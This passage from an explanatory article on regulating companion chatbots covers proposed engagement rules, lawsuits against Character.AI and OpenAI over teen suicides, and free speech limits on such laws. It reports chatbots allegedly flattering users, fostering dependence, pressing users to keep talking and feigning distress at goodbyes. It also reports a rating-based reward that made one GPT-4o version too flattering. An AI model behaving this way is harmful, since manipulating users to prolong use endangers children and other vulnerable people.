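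These abandoned rules came closest to addressing the incentive that critics blame, but they would have been hard to enforce. A regulator would need a company's training records and release tests to find out whether it rewards its chatbot for getting another message from the user, whereas anyone can check whether a notice appears after three hours.

Lawmakers also have to decide which chatbots count as companions. *Intimate functionality*, a Tech Policy Press commentary on a British debate, warns that a rule limited to features made for sexually explicit conversation would leave out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although people use them for company too. The British government's safety guidance for AI in education already says to avoid flattery and interactions designed to prolong use.

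### Lawsuits over chatbots that keep people talking

Families have sued chatbot companies under existing law. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had grown deeply attached to one of the app's characters, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had deliberately designed the product to make children dependent on it. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the claims because its characters' messages were speech that users had a right to receive.

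In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The question was still open when the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. Like the states' deal with Meta, these settlements don't establish that the design caused the harm.

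The case that most directly repeats the argument about infinite scroll is against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued over his conversations with GPT-4o. In their complaint, they allege that OpenAI designed it to foster dependence by remembering intimate details, showing human-like empathy, flattering users, being constantly available and pressing them to continue the conversation. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too soon and had built it to hold people's attention.

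OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the complaint, it said he had broken its terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and anyone from getting around its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

To win the engagement claim, the family would have to show that the design prolonged Adam's use and that the longer use contributed to his death. Public evidence supports some of this. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and that a reward based on users' ratings helped make one version of GPT-4o too flattering. But that version came out in late April 2025, after Adam had died. The company has not disclosed any reward for longer conversations, so the family would need internal records to prove one existed.

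### Free speech and users' choices

A court that treats a chatbot's replies as protected speech could still uphold some laws against prolonging use. A rule that requires a pause after two hours applies whatever the chatbot has written, much as a limit on infinite scroll applies whatever people post. A ban on chatbots feigning distress when a user says goodbye restricts messages because of what they express, so American courts would probably examine it more strictly. If so, the remedies that target the conversation most precisely would also be the hardest to defend in those courts.

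Legislatures could reduce this risk by regulating what a company does before its chatbot writes any message. For example, a law might forbid companies to train a model by rewarding it when minors reply, without banning any particular sentence. Companies could still object that choosing how a model writes is an editorial decision, like choosing what to print.

Required notices raise a different free speech problem, because the state makes a company say something it might prefer not to. American courts are fairly tolerant of such requirements when the statement is factual and uncontroversial. "You are talking to an AI" easily meets that standard, but "You should take a break" is advice, and a company could reasonably dispute that it suits every user after three hours.

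Companies can also argue that users choose to stay, since they can stop replying at any time, and that most people use the product without trouble. For the student with her proof, this is a good argument, and a law that ended her conversation would make her worse off.

The argument is weaker when the company has tried to change the user's choice. For example, the extra messages that people sent to Jessie after saying goodbye were poor evidence of what they preferred. The argument is weaker still for children and for people with delusions, whose judgement the law already treats with more caution. A court could accept that an adult freely chose a two-hour conversation and still hold the company responsible for what its chatbot wrote when that adult tried to leave.
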